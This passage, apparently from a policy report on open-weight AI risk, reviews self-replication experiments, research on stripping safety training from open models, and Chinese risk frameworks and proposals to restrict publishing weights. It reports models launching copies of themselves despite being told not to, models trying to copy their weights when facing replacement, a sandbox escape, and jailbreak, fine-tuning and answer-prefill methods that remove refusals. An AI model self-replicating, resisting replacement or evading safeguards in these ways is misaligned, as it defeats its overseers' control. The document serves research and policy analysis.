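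The laboratory tested 18 models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 21 configurations, and ran ten trials of each. Ten configurations launched a copy in every trial and three never did. Launching copies was a sensible way to do the job, so these figures partly measure competence. Launching more copies than needed is a better sign of danger. Qwen 2.5 72B did so in every trial, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet restored the service every time without launching extra copies.

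The laboratory then repeated the test on four models with an added instruction not to use or interfere with the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped launching copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini launched them in two trials out of ten, down from nine. Qwen3 32B still launched copies in nine trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten. The laboratory considers Claude Sonnet 4 a minimal risk because it never launched more copies than the task required. That rating seems generous, since the model copied itself in every trial despite being told not to use the resources it needed to do so. When the researchers also threatened o4-mini with shutdown and replacement, it launched copies in three trials instead of two, which is too small a change to show that the threat had an effect.

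In February 2026, Liu and colleagues at the laboratory published a harder version of the test. The system had to keep a service available while an automatic process kept removing running copies of it. Adding copies to the existing service helped only briefly because the process removed them too, so to succeed the system had to set up a new, independent service. The table compares some of the models' results on the two tests.

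| Model | July 2025: launched a copy | July 2025: launched too many | February 2026: launched a copy | February 2026: set up an independent service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
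| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |

Only seven of the 21 configurations set up an independent service. Many of the others kept adding copies to a service that the automatic process was taking apart. Even the successful ones stayed in the same cluster, where an administrator could have deleted them.

Where these models ran matters for the argument about open weights. Claude and GPT-4o stayed on their companies' servers, so the systems copied only the program that sends requests to the model. In July 2025 the laboratory also used DeepSeek's models through an online service, because it lacked the computing power to run them itself. If it did the same in February, only one successful move, in a single trial of Qwen3 32B, came from a model whose own weights were running on the cluster. The February results therefore mostly show how well models solve a cluster-management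 problem, and they contain little evidence about weights spreading.

The self-replication test in the February report also used older models, from 2024 and the first half of 2025, although other parts of the report cover newer systems such as GPT-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The test therefore provides little evidence about what the strongest open-weight models of 2026 could do.

The laboratory reached a milder verdict than the Fudan team. Its July 2025 report proposes an early-warning score based on how often a system copies itself and how far it overshoots, and several Qwen models score in the warning range. The report's overall ratings are not quite consistent, since the summary puts most models in the green zone for self-replication but the chapter on self-replication puts AI agents in the yellow zone. The report places no model beyond the red line, which it defines as unauthorised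 replication that causes widespread disruption to digital infrastructure. The two Shanghai teams disagree about the red line partly because the Fudan team defines it as the ability to self-replicate. The laboratory says no test in a closed-off environment (a sandbox) can show whether a model has crossed its red line, so engineers and security experts would have to judge.

### From copying to surviving

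In 2023 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, described what a system would have to do to keep running on its own. As Pan and colleagues quote the description, the system would make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to get more computing power. It would install itself on new machines, improve itself there, and recognise when a strategy was failing and try another. The Fudan models installed themselves on a new machine and recovered from errors, but they did not earn money, find their own hardware or improve themselves.

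Computing power is a serious obstacle for a model that copies itself. An ordinary computer virus is tiny and runs on almost any computer, whereas a large model occupies expensive processors for as long as it runs. A model with 14 billion weights takes up about 7 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight, as in the Fudan team's first run. Kimi K2, with a trillion weights, would take up about 500 gigabytes at the same compression. A small model could fit on many machines but would probably be bad at earning money and avoiding discovery. A model good enough for those tasks would likely need scarce, expensive hardware whose owners would notice if someone else were using it.

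The system would also have to go months without being found or shut down. The Fudan researchers set a time limit on each trial, which they compared to the time before a human supervisor notices an escape, but nobody in the experiment was looking for the copy. On the real internet, the owner of a machine can investigate an unexplained electricity bill, and a cloud company can close an account that doesn't pay.

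Pan and colleagues answered part of this criticism in their second paper. They treat obtaining resources and self-replication as separate abilities, and their experiments tested the second. They also point out that people already give AI assistants access to other machines, for example to manage servers, and that an assistant may come across passwords in the files it reads. The explicit request to replicate stands in for one that a malicious person might make.

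This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not support the conclusions Pan and colleagues drew in 2024. They wrote that if the world remained unaware of the risk, AI systems would take over more computing devices, "form an AI species" and collude against human beings. Ten trials on a prepared machine cannot show that, and the researchers left the more demanding scenario, in which a system first earns money and acquires processors, to future work.

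Newer research has weakened one of the objections. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) divides self-replication into breaking into a machine and copying the system onto it, and notes that Qwen 2.5 32B had direct access to the target when it achieved its 70% success rate. The title claims that models can now do both. The paper also refers to an incident in which Mythos, a hosted Anthropic model, found and exploited real software flaws and escaped from a sandbox, but did not copy its weights. The Fudan team had to give its models login details, and that limitation is now less reassuring than it was in 2025. Breaking into machines could also reduce a model's need for money, since the owner of a hijacked computer pays for the electricity. It would not by itself keep the intruder hidden, and owners who discover a break-in usually try to end it.

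Even a system that could do all this would need something to prompt it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an experiment in which more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate under operational pressure, and another in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning they were about to be replaced. OpenAI nevertheless no longer holds back a release because of this ability. According to the same paper, the second version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, moved self-replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category.

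### What public weights change

A hosted model would have to steal its own weights to escape, but an open-weight model would not. Publishing the weights therefore removes the main obstacle if an escaped model could easily cover its running costs and hide. If those steps are harder than theft, an escaped open-weight model would soon fail for the same reasons as a stolen one.

For the models in the Fudan studies, paying for computing power and avoiding detection were probably harder than copying themselves. That may change with later models, or even with the same ones, because better scaffolds and further fine-tuning can make a model more capable after its weights are published, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

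Open weights make a larger difference once something has gone wrong. Pan and colleagues contrast their experiment with a test in which Anthropic asked a model to write a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. The worm would rely on a hosted model for its decisions, so the company running that model could cut the worm off however far it had spread. A system that carries its own weights keeps working on a local network with no outside connection. Defenders would have to find every running copy, and any copy they missed could spread again.

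Model weights do nothing until someone runs them, and that person can normally stop the program. The millions of downloaded copies are therefore still under human control, and none of this means that each download is a small step towards disaster.

Those copies could still help a runaway system indirectly. If defenders removed every running instance, anyone with the stored files could start another. A runaway copy of Qwen would also attract little attention because so many businesses run the model, whereas a company's secret model would look suspicious on an unknown server.

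Pan and colleagues also warn that malicious people could set off self-replication in a model that has no tendency towards it. If the weights are open, no developer can see this and intervene, and the person can first retrain the model to be more persistent or less likely to refuse. Refusals would hinder a methodical attacker only slightly, if at all, so the training that the Fudan team recommended would protect mainly against accidents.

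Public weights have also helped researchers study the danger. Pan and colleagues at Fudan could run their experiments only because Meta, Alibaba and other companies had published their models, and others can repeat the experiments to check the results. They complained that OpenAI and Google had revealed too little about their own tests for outsiders to do the same.

According to Pan and colleagues, models that can copy themselves may have been public since June 2024. Withholding another model only because it can copy itself would therefore achieve very little. There is a much stronger case for withholding the first model that could also break into machines, support itself and avoid discovery, because its release would supply the abilities that earlier open models lacked. Even some Chinese organisations that take the dangers of AI seriously give this argument little weight. When Concordia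 AI and Z.ai later listed the risks that open release increases, they did not include loss of control.

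## 2024–2026: Evidence that published safeguards can be removed

That list comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), whose eight contributors work at Concordia AI and Z.ai. It deals mostly with misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm. The contributors point out that once the weights are public, safety training is the only protection left. The misuse argument therefore depends on whether this training survives when other people alter the model.

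### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A hosted model's trained refusals work alongside filters and account monitoring. The filters are separate programs, and Casper and colleagues note that anyone who runs the model on their own machine can easily disable them. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so everyone who downloads the model receives them.

Trained refusals have to withstand the most skilled attackers, not just the average user. Tse and colleagues describe four groups of potential attackers, from ordinary users who rely on tricks that others have published to organisations with as much expertise and computing power as a developer. If even one professional team strips the safeguards from a model and uploads the result, anyone can download it, including people who could never have removed the safeguards themselves.

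People already share altered models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found variants built for malicious tasks. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The number of altered text models shows how easy they are to get, but it doesn't measure the harm they do, since some users probably want them for harmless purposes such as writing crime fiction.

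### Undoing safety training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, from an enormous body of text. Developers then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. *Shadow Alignment* (2023) reports that 100 question-and-answer pairs were enough to break safety training based on about 100,000 examples.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers an explanation it calls elasticity. Safety training changes a model only superficially, and the model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. The paper argues that if attackers found more advanced ways of exploiting this, safeguards would become much easier to break and open release would favour attackers over defenders.

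Chinese researchers were among those who found that attackers need very little material to remove a model's safeguards. In *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs* (2024), Yi and colleagues found that the safety-trained model can itself produce the harmful questions and answers an attacker would train it on, so the attacker does not need to collect them. Tse and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt how long published safeguards will last.

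*Emulated Disalignment* (2024), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, showed that an attacker can reverse a model's safety training without training it further. Developers often publish a model in two versions, one straight from pretraining and one with safety training. The researchers compared the outputs of the two and steered the model in the opposite direction from the safety training. In tests on four model families, the attack doubled the harmfulness of the pretrained versions and produced the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of 48 comparisons. Stronger safety training made the attack more effective because there was more to reverse. A developer could obstruct this method by keeping the pretrained version private, but that would not prevent fine-tuning.

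Zhou and colleagues, scientists at a leading Chinese laboratory, wrote that their findings "highlight the need to reassess the open accessibility of language models", even of models with safety training. They were addressing open release specifically, more than two years before the Dialogues' London statement. However, they did not propose keeping weights closed, and the early models they tested were far weaker than those of 2026.

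Others drew different conclusions from similar evidence. *Shadow Alignment* calls for better safeguards so that open models can flourish. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* argues that developers who cannot limit a model's behaviour should limit its distribution. Both responses are reasonable, because the experiments show that refusals are easy to remove but do not measure how dangerous the model is without them.

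Users can also damage safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could make it less safe without noticing. Even a developer that trusts its users therefore can't assume that its safety training will last.

### What happened with DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. According to Tse and colleagues, the R1 case shows that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still jailbreak the model, and that later fine-tuning can further weaken its protections. They cite the paper in which DeepSeek's researchers described R1, which Nature published in September, almost eight months after the weights and too late for any warning in it to affect the release.

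Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests the safeguards of AI models, had started testing R1 within weeks of its release. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a smaller 70-billion-weight model from the R1 family and three models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune through their online services (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro). They measured the effect with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests for which another language model grades how specific and convincing each answer is.

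Before the fine-tuning, the four models refused almost every request, and none had a harmfulness score above 6%. Afterwards they refused very few requests, and all scored above 80%. The team tried more than 30 versions of the attack, and even the request that the models refused most often got an answer seven times.

One altered version of the R1 model scored over 93% for harmfulness, but it no longer produced reasoning and its answers had become much worse, so it would be of little use to an attacker. The automatic grading did not detect this decline, so Murphy and colleagues read answers from the version behind their main result. Most were detailed, and some included reasoning. This makes the finding more credible, although a convincing answer about a weapon may still be wrong. They tested the full R1, which has 671 billion weights, only with jailbreak prompts, so their evidence that fine-tuning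 would remove its safeguards is indirect.

They recommended that developers test a model's "evil twin", an equally capable version that refuses nothing. For an open-weight model, this means judging the risk of release as if the model had no safety training. Few developers seem to test with open release in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four criteria for testing such models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

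### Tests of newer Chinese models

The safeguards of some Chinese models of 2026 could be bypassed without changing the weights. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but each of the three jailbreaks the team tried succeeded at least 98% of the time in every area. The jailbroken model was almost as good at biology, chemistry and programming as before.

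None of the attacks required expertise in machine learning. The researchers estimated that the easiest took 15 minutes of effort and the hardest took two and a half hours. The easiest was a prompt that someone had shared on social media to break an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one.

All these tests used DeepSeek's own online service, so they are evidence that the model's safeguards were weak but provide little evidence about what fine-tuning would add. DeepSeek could still block the prompts on its service but not in downloaded copies, and Struppek and colleagues warn that this could allow widespread misuse indefinitely.

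SaferAI, another safety non-profit, found even less protection in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that could serve research or weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. A user would not have needed to remove any safeguard from GLM-5.2 to get help with these tasks. Many dual-use tasks have legitimate purposes, though, so the result doesn't show that the model would help someone who openly asked for a weapon.

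Some Chinese open models are better protected. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 open models from 13 families, with between 3 billion and 235 billion weights. The three safest were one of Alibaba's Qwen models and two models from OpenAI. But it also found that one type of attack made success 3.4 times as likely on average, and raised the success rate against ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct from 0.6% to 96.5%.

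That attack requires control over how the model's answer begins. A company that hosts a model can deny its customers this control, but anyone who runs the weights has it. A low success rate for ordinary prompts can therefore make an open-weight model seem safer than it is.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

In its first Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform report, covering the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that open-weight and proprietary models were broadly similar in capability and safety, although the very strongest were mostly proprietary. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports one exception, biological risks, where open-weight models scored notably lower.

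Most models in both groups had weak protections. On a test with 31 jailbreak methods, where a higher score means stronger safeguards, 40% of the models scored above 80 and 20% below 60. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of the models refused more than four-fifths of the requests, while 35% refused fewer than one-fifth.

Open-weight and hosted models with similar scores at release can still differ greatly in risk, because these tests measured how models respond to requests and jailbreaks, not how they behave after fine-tuning. If both models score 85, the hosted one will keep its refusals and can get additional filters, while any user of the open-weight one can remove the training that produced its score.

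Concordia AI's later updates suggest that overall risk can rise even as safeguards improve, if models become more capable at the same time. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform at the World AI Conference, it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. Changes in the new version may account for some of the August increase.

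### Hosted models fail as well

Defenders of open release can point out that hosting has not made models secure. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work for many different requests) in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fine-tuning by Murphy and colleagues removed refusals from three hosted models as thoroughly as from the open one.

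Companies that host models can still respond to such discoveries. Murphy and colleagues observed that a simple filter on the models' answers would have protected the hosted models against their attack, and the companies could have added one the same day. They also found that most jailbreak prompts were less effective than fine-tuning, which a host does not have to offer. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper said that a developer that uses all the available layers of protection can make a hosted model very secure, though not perfectly secure, against consistent misuse. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a developer permanently loses its options for control once the weights are public.

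But being able to repair a hosted model only helps if the company does so. The old jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was already public, and DeepSeek had not blocked it even on its own service. Casper expects a major act of terrorism involving AI to come from either an open-weight model or a poorly protected hosted one. A carelessly hosted model may be no safer at first than an open-weight one, but the company can still fix it later.

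Attackers can also choose among models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", measures how much an attacker would have to spend to break each of four leading models reliably. If a badly protected hosted model can already help with an attack, withholding the weights of an equally capable model will achieve little until somebody fixes the hosted one. But a company or regulator could do so within days, which would be impossible after an open release. Poor protection of hosted models is therefore a good argument for stricter rules on hosting, but a weak one for publishing dangerous weights.

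### The cost of hardware

Another reply is that most people can't afford to run the largest models. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* puts the cost of removing that model's safeguards at less than $200, including rent for the single graphics processor required. The largest open-weight models of 2026 have more than ten times as many weights. Tse and colleagues accept that altering or running them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

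This does limit misuse, but altering a model and running it have separate costs. A team pays to alter the model only once, and everyone who downloads the result avoids that cost. Each user still has to buy or rent hardware to run it. A cloud company could refuse to rent to criminals, but only if it knew what they were doing.

The protection the cost provides depends on the crime. A fraud operation that wants to send millions of messages needs a lot of computing power, although a smaller and cheaper model would probably do. A group that wants help with a biological weapon might need the strongest model, but only for a limited number of questions, so it could rent the necessary machines for a few days.

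Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. So removing them adds the most danger in the largest models, which are also the most expensive to alter.

### Removing the knowledge before training

Filtering the training data, which the Dialogues' London statement recommended, should hold up better than trained refusals because the dangerous knowledge never enters the weights.

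In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove dangerous knowledge. The models resisted attempts to teach them that knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. According to the study, this was more than ten times the resistance achieved by earlier methods that altered a finished model. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

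*Language Models Resist Alignment* had said that cleaning the data was effective but took too many resources. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filter also discarded many harmless documents, which could be a bigger problem for a commercial model that has to be good at biology.

The main limit of filtering is that filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it along with a question, as a search tool might. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one defence among several. It would help most against people who don't know what to look for, and least against a group that already has the relevant papers and wants help understanding them.

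Results have also varied between models and subjects. Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They read the research as showing that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. Hacking is a particular problem because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so removing it would also make the model less useful for finding and fixing software flaws.

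Other researchers have tried to make a finished model's safeguards harder to remove. In unlearning, the developer trains the model to lose specific knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that these methods often hide the knowledge instead of erasing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. A related approach, tamper-resistant training, aims to make removing a safeguard almost as expensive as training the model again. So far, the resulting safeguards have usually failed against the full range of changes a user can make.

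Two newer ideas would let developers keep some control over a model after releasing it. A developer could train dangerous capabilities into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the public release, or encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with the developer's permission. Researchers have demonstrated the separation only on small models, and nobody has shown that the encryption works on frontier models.

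Casper and colleagues doubt that any such method can be permanent, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They consider it more realistic to make harmful changes slow and expensive. That would still be valuable for a model whose safeguards could otherwise be removed in an afternoon, provided that nobody who does remove them uploads the modified model.

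## 2025–2026: Which capabilities count as too dangerous

Making harmful changes slow and expensive matters only for models that could do serious damage after those changes, so a developer needs a way to recognise such models before it uploads the weights. The most detailed Chinese attempt to provide one is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 alongside the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and version 2.0 in July 2026.

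### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

A red line in the framework is an outcome that the two organisations consider unacceptable. A yellow line is an early-warning sign, and a developer whose model crosses one must strengthen its safety and security measures. Liu and colleagues at the laboratory used version 1.0 to assess existing models in July 2025. They treat yellow lines as concrete scenarios that could contribute to a red-line outcome. In the self-replication tests described above, launching too many copies therefore counted as a yellow line, and widespread disruption as the red line.

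The lines divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is manageable. The developer can deploy the model routinely and continues to monitor it.
- **Yellow:** the developer has to add stronger safeguards and control how it deploys the model.
- **Red:** the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

Developers cannot observe most red-line outcomes in a laboratory, and the red lines are meant to prevent those outcomes, so a developer has to judge in advance whether its model could cause one. Most practical decisions therefore depend on the yellow lines. A developer that sets a yellow line too high can add controls after the first worrying incident if it hosts the model, but if it has published the weights, it can only apply the lesson to its next model.

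Version 2.0 has red lines for five kinds of danger: cyber offence, biological threats, chemical threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Tse and colleagues, whose work on open weights builds on it, describe a procedure with six stages. A developer identifies what could go wrong, sets its thresholds, and tests the model during development and after deployment. It then assigns the model to a zone and applies the safeguards that zone requires. The last stage, governance, consists of the risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability that are supposed to make the developer follow the other five.

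### Environment, threat source and capability

The framework's users consider three things together to decide how a danger could become real. The deployment environment is the setting where the model runs, including its users, local regulations and any oversight. The threat source is whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, an operator's mistake or a tendency in the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards.

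Tse and colleagues single out bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether a particular harm can happen. For example, a gang might already write convincing fraudulent emails but have nobody who can turn a software flaw into a working attack. A model that writes better emails would add little to the danger compared with one that can write the attack. An average score across many tests could easily hide this difference.

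This analysis also explains why one model can belong in different zones. If a company offers a model to everybody rather than to a few hundred registered security firms, the model's capability stays the same, but there is less oversight and there are many more potential attackers. Publishing the weights is an extreme version of offering the model to everybody.

The general framework applies its lines to development and deployment as a whole, and many of its procedures assume that the developer keeps control of the model. In version 2.0, the measures for yellow-zone models include checking who the users are, restricting what they can send and receive through an API, and overseeing where and how the model runs. These measures are sensible for a hosted model, but a developer that publishes the weights can no longer enforce any of them. Concordia AI and Z.ai later adapted the zones to open weights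 for this reason.

The choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights matters most in the yellow zone, where the risk is tolerable under conditions that only a host can maintain. It matters less in the red zone, where suspending deployment rules out both.

### What the laboratory tested

Liu and colleagues tested models for seven risks in July 2025. The table shows what each risk would look like in a model and where they placed the models.

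| Risk | What the tests looked for | Placement, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; getting from a software flaw to a working attack without help | All below the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Knowledge of dangerous substances, willingness to share it, and skill at finding errors in biological laboratory procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most |
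| Persuasion and manipulation | Large shifts in the opinions of people or other models after a conversation | Most in yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | False statements that contradict the model's own beliefs; deliberately poor performance in tests | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to accept the developers' goal while secretly pursuing another | All below the yellow line |
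| Self-replication | Setting up a complete working copy on other machines without supervision | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to defraud people | No zone assigned |

They did not assign collusion to a zone because it is a risk of whole systems, and a single model's capability is not enough to assess it.

All 18 models were available before 10 July 2025. Thirteen had open weights, including eight from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. None of the 18 crossed a red line. If one of the open models had, the laboratory could have warned people, but the developer could no longer have suspended its release. Testing released models is a good way to find out how the field is changing, but somebody has to run the same tests before the upload if they are to affect the decision to release weights.

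Some placements are also much more reassuring than others. For cyber offence, the laboratory drew a definite conclusion from tests in which a model either obtains the hidden text or fails to. For biology and chemistry, it could not exclude the yellow zone for most models and wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling before it could say more. A company that wanted to publish one of these models could not treat that result as a finding that the model is safe.

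If most models are in the yellow zone for persuasion, a developer that followed the framework would have to place controls on most models, which is incompatible with how many companies release them. Either the companies are too relaxed or the threshold is too low to pick out the models that deserve special concern. The test measures changes of opinion, which a model can bring about with a good argument. The laboratory's description of the risk emphasizes hidden or unfair influence that often works against the person's interests, which is more worrying and much harder to score.

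Newer models tended to score lower on safety than older ones for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, so companies were releasing more capable models without matching safety improvements in these areas. A green placement in July 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the safety of models released since.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published version 1.5 of the assessment. They made the cyber scenarios more complex and added a self-replication test in which the system had to survive with limited resources. They also cut the number of risks from seven to five, leaving out collusion and the whole area of biology and chemistry. The lack of biology and chemistry is a significant gap for anyone deciding about open weights, because the laboratory had been least able to say which zone the models belonged in for that area.

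AI Safety in China's August 2026 update on Concordia AI's risk monitor mentions a key threshold. That threshold belongs to a project separate from the framework and is not necessarily one of the framework's red lines.

### A model that knows about pathogens

Suppose a company has trained a language model that can answer questions about pathogens as well as an experienced virologist and refuses only 20% of dangerous questions. About a third of the models in Concordia AI's first monitoring report refused an even smaller share of one set of harmful biology questions.

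The company would start with what the model can do. Someone with access to a library can find many facts about a virus, but learning to explain why an experiment with it failed normally takes years of laboratory work, so troubleshooting is more likely to be the bottleneck. Liu and colleagues tested troubleshooting separately from factual knowledge because a model that can diagnose errors in a procedure could lower the technical barrier for someone trying to develop a complex biological weapon. If the company's model does well on both tests, its enabling capability is high.

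The company would then consider who might use that capability. A curious student with no laboratory could learn alarming things and still be unable to make anything. A well-funded group with equipment and some training could gain much more, because the model might get the group past the step where it was stuck. An honest scientist could cause an accident by following a confident but wrong answer.

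If the company hosts the model for registered research institutes, it can verify their identity, filter the model's answers and close the account of any institute that misuses it. The filters can make up for many of the missing refusals. Under these conditions the model would probably belong in the yellow zone. Placing it in the red zone would require evidence that it could help bring about an unacceptable outcome, such as a mass-casualty attack. Expert answers alone aren't enough evidence, because an attacker would still need materials, equipment and the skill to use them.

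Publishing the weights would remove the identity checks and filters, leaving only the model's refusals, which already fail four times out of five. If the company trained the model to refuse nineteen questions in twenty, the hosted service would improve. The training would do little for the open version, because the enabling capability is defined without additional safeguards and an attacker can undo the training.

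The laboratory's test assesses hazardous knowledge and the tendency to refuse together and gives a single zone for both. This suits a hosted model, whose users encounter the two in combination, but it can be misleading for open weights. A model that has extensive hazardous knowledge but refuses to share it might look about as safe as a model that has none, although only the lack of knowledge is likely to last once other people can retrain the model. A developer considering open release would want a separate knowledge score, from the kind of "evil twin" that Murphy and colleagues recommended testing.

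The company could lower that score by filtering the training data, but this would make the model less useful to biologists. One reasonable plan would be to publish a filtered version and keep the full one on its servers for vetted institutes. The framework's yellow-zone measures would still work for the full version, which needs them.

The company could not rely on the cost of hardware to keep the knowledge from people who would misuse it. The laboratory's general tests included GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which uses step-by-step reasoning, answered 68.2% correctly, close to the 69.7% scored by DeepSeek's R1, which has about twenty times as many weights. The best hosted model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 77.8%. Qwen3 32B was much further behind R1 on GAIA, a test of practical tasks that take several steps and often require tools, scoring 26.1%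 against R1's 50.3%. By mid-2025, a fairly small open model could hold a great deal of scientific knowledge while being much worse at acting on it, but where a danger depends mainly on good answers, a person can take the actions instead.

### Huang Li's negative list

Under the framework, the company in this example would largely decide for itself. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Huang Li, a Chinese scholar of technology governance, argued in a 2026 article that the government should make such decisions by drawing up a negative list of models whose weights nobody may publish. A major project of China's National Social Science Fund supported her research.

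The list would cover any model whose weights someone could use to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find system vulnerabilities. The pathogen model would very probably be on the list, even if nobody could show that it would lead to an attack. Its developer could apparently still offer it as a hosted service, since Huang's ban is on publishing the weights.

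This proposal links a dangerous capability to closed weights more directly than the other Chinese proposals so far. The Beijing red lines imply closed weights only with an added argument about irreversibility, and the framework implies them only because it relies on safeguards that stop working after publication. A legal ban would also reduce the competitive pressure to publish. Under a voluntary framework, a company that keeps its model closed may lose users to a rival that publishes, but a ban would apply to both, at least within China.

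The weakness of Huang's criterion, as the Jamestown Foundation summarises it, is that the words "could be used" set no minimum amount of help. Many components of chemical weapons also have industrial uses, so a model that is good at ordinary chemistry might qualify. The vulnerability criterion is even broader, because any capable programming model can find some flaws in software, and programmers use such models for this purpose. The criterion could also refer to flaws in products built on the model, which attackers can look for more easily when they have the weights. In that case, it would apply to every open-weight model.

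Officials would therefore need a threshold before they could use the list. One option is to ban a new model only if it makes a dangerous task substantially easier than it is with what people can already download. This would bring back the marginal-risk problem that the Beijing statement left unresolved, but without any such comparison, the list would either ban most strong models or let officials apply it as they pleased.

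In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a more graduated scheme at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file details with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls. In principle, developers would keep core technology that bears on national security closed, or open it only within strictly controlled limits. At the same meeting, Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the familiar worry that nobody can recall or trace published weights.

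Chen's categories cover strategic value as well as danger. A model might count as core technology because a foreign competitor would benefit from it, even if it could not help anyone make a weapon. A rule based on these categories could keep the same weights closed as a safety rule would, but for different reasons. The Jamestown Foundation found that, as of August 2026, tiered control of open weights was gaining support among scholars and in state media but had not yet entered legislation.

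### Where the lists agree and who would apply them

| Proposal | Capabilities or technology covered | Effect on weights | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines, 2024 | Self-copying and self-improvement, seeking power, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, deceiving overseers | None stated | Developers would have to show safety; governments would register models |
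| Framework 2.0, 2026 | Cyber offence, biological and chemical threats, persuasion and manipulation, loss of control | Red suspends deployment of any kind; yellow requires controls that publication removes | Mainly developers, through internal committees and boards |
| Huang's negative list, 2026 | Help with biological or chemical weapons, finding system vulnerabilities | Ban on publication | Government |
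| Chen's three tiers, 2026 | Strategic, frontier and national-security technology | Security assessment, or little or no open release | Government |

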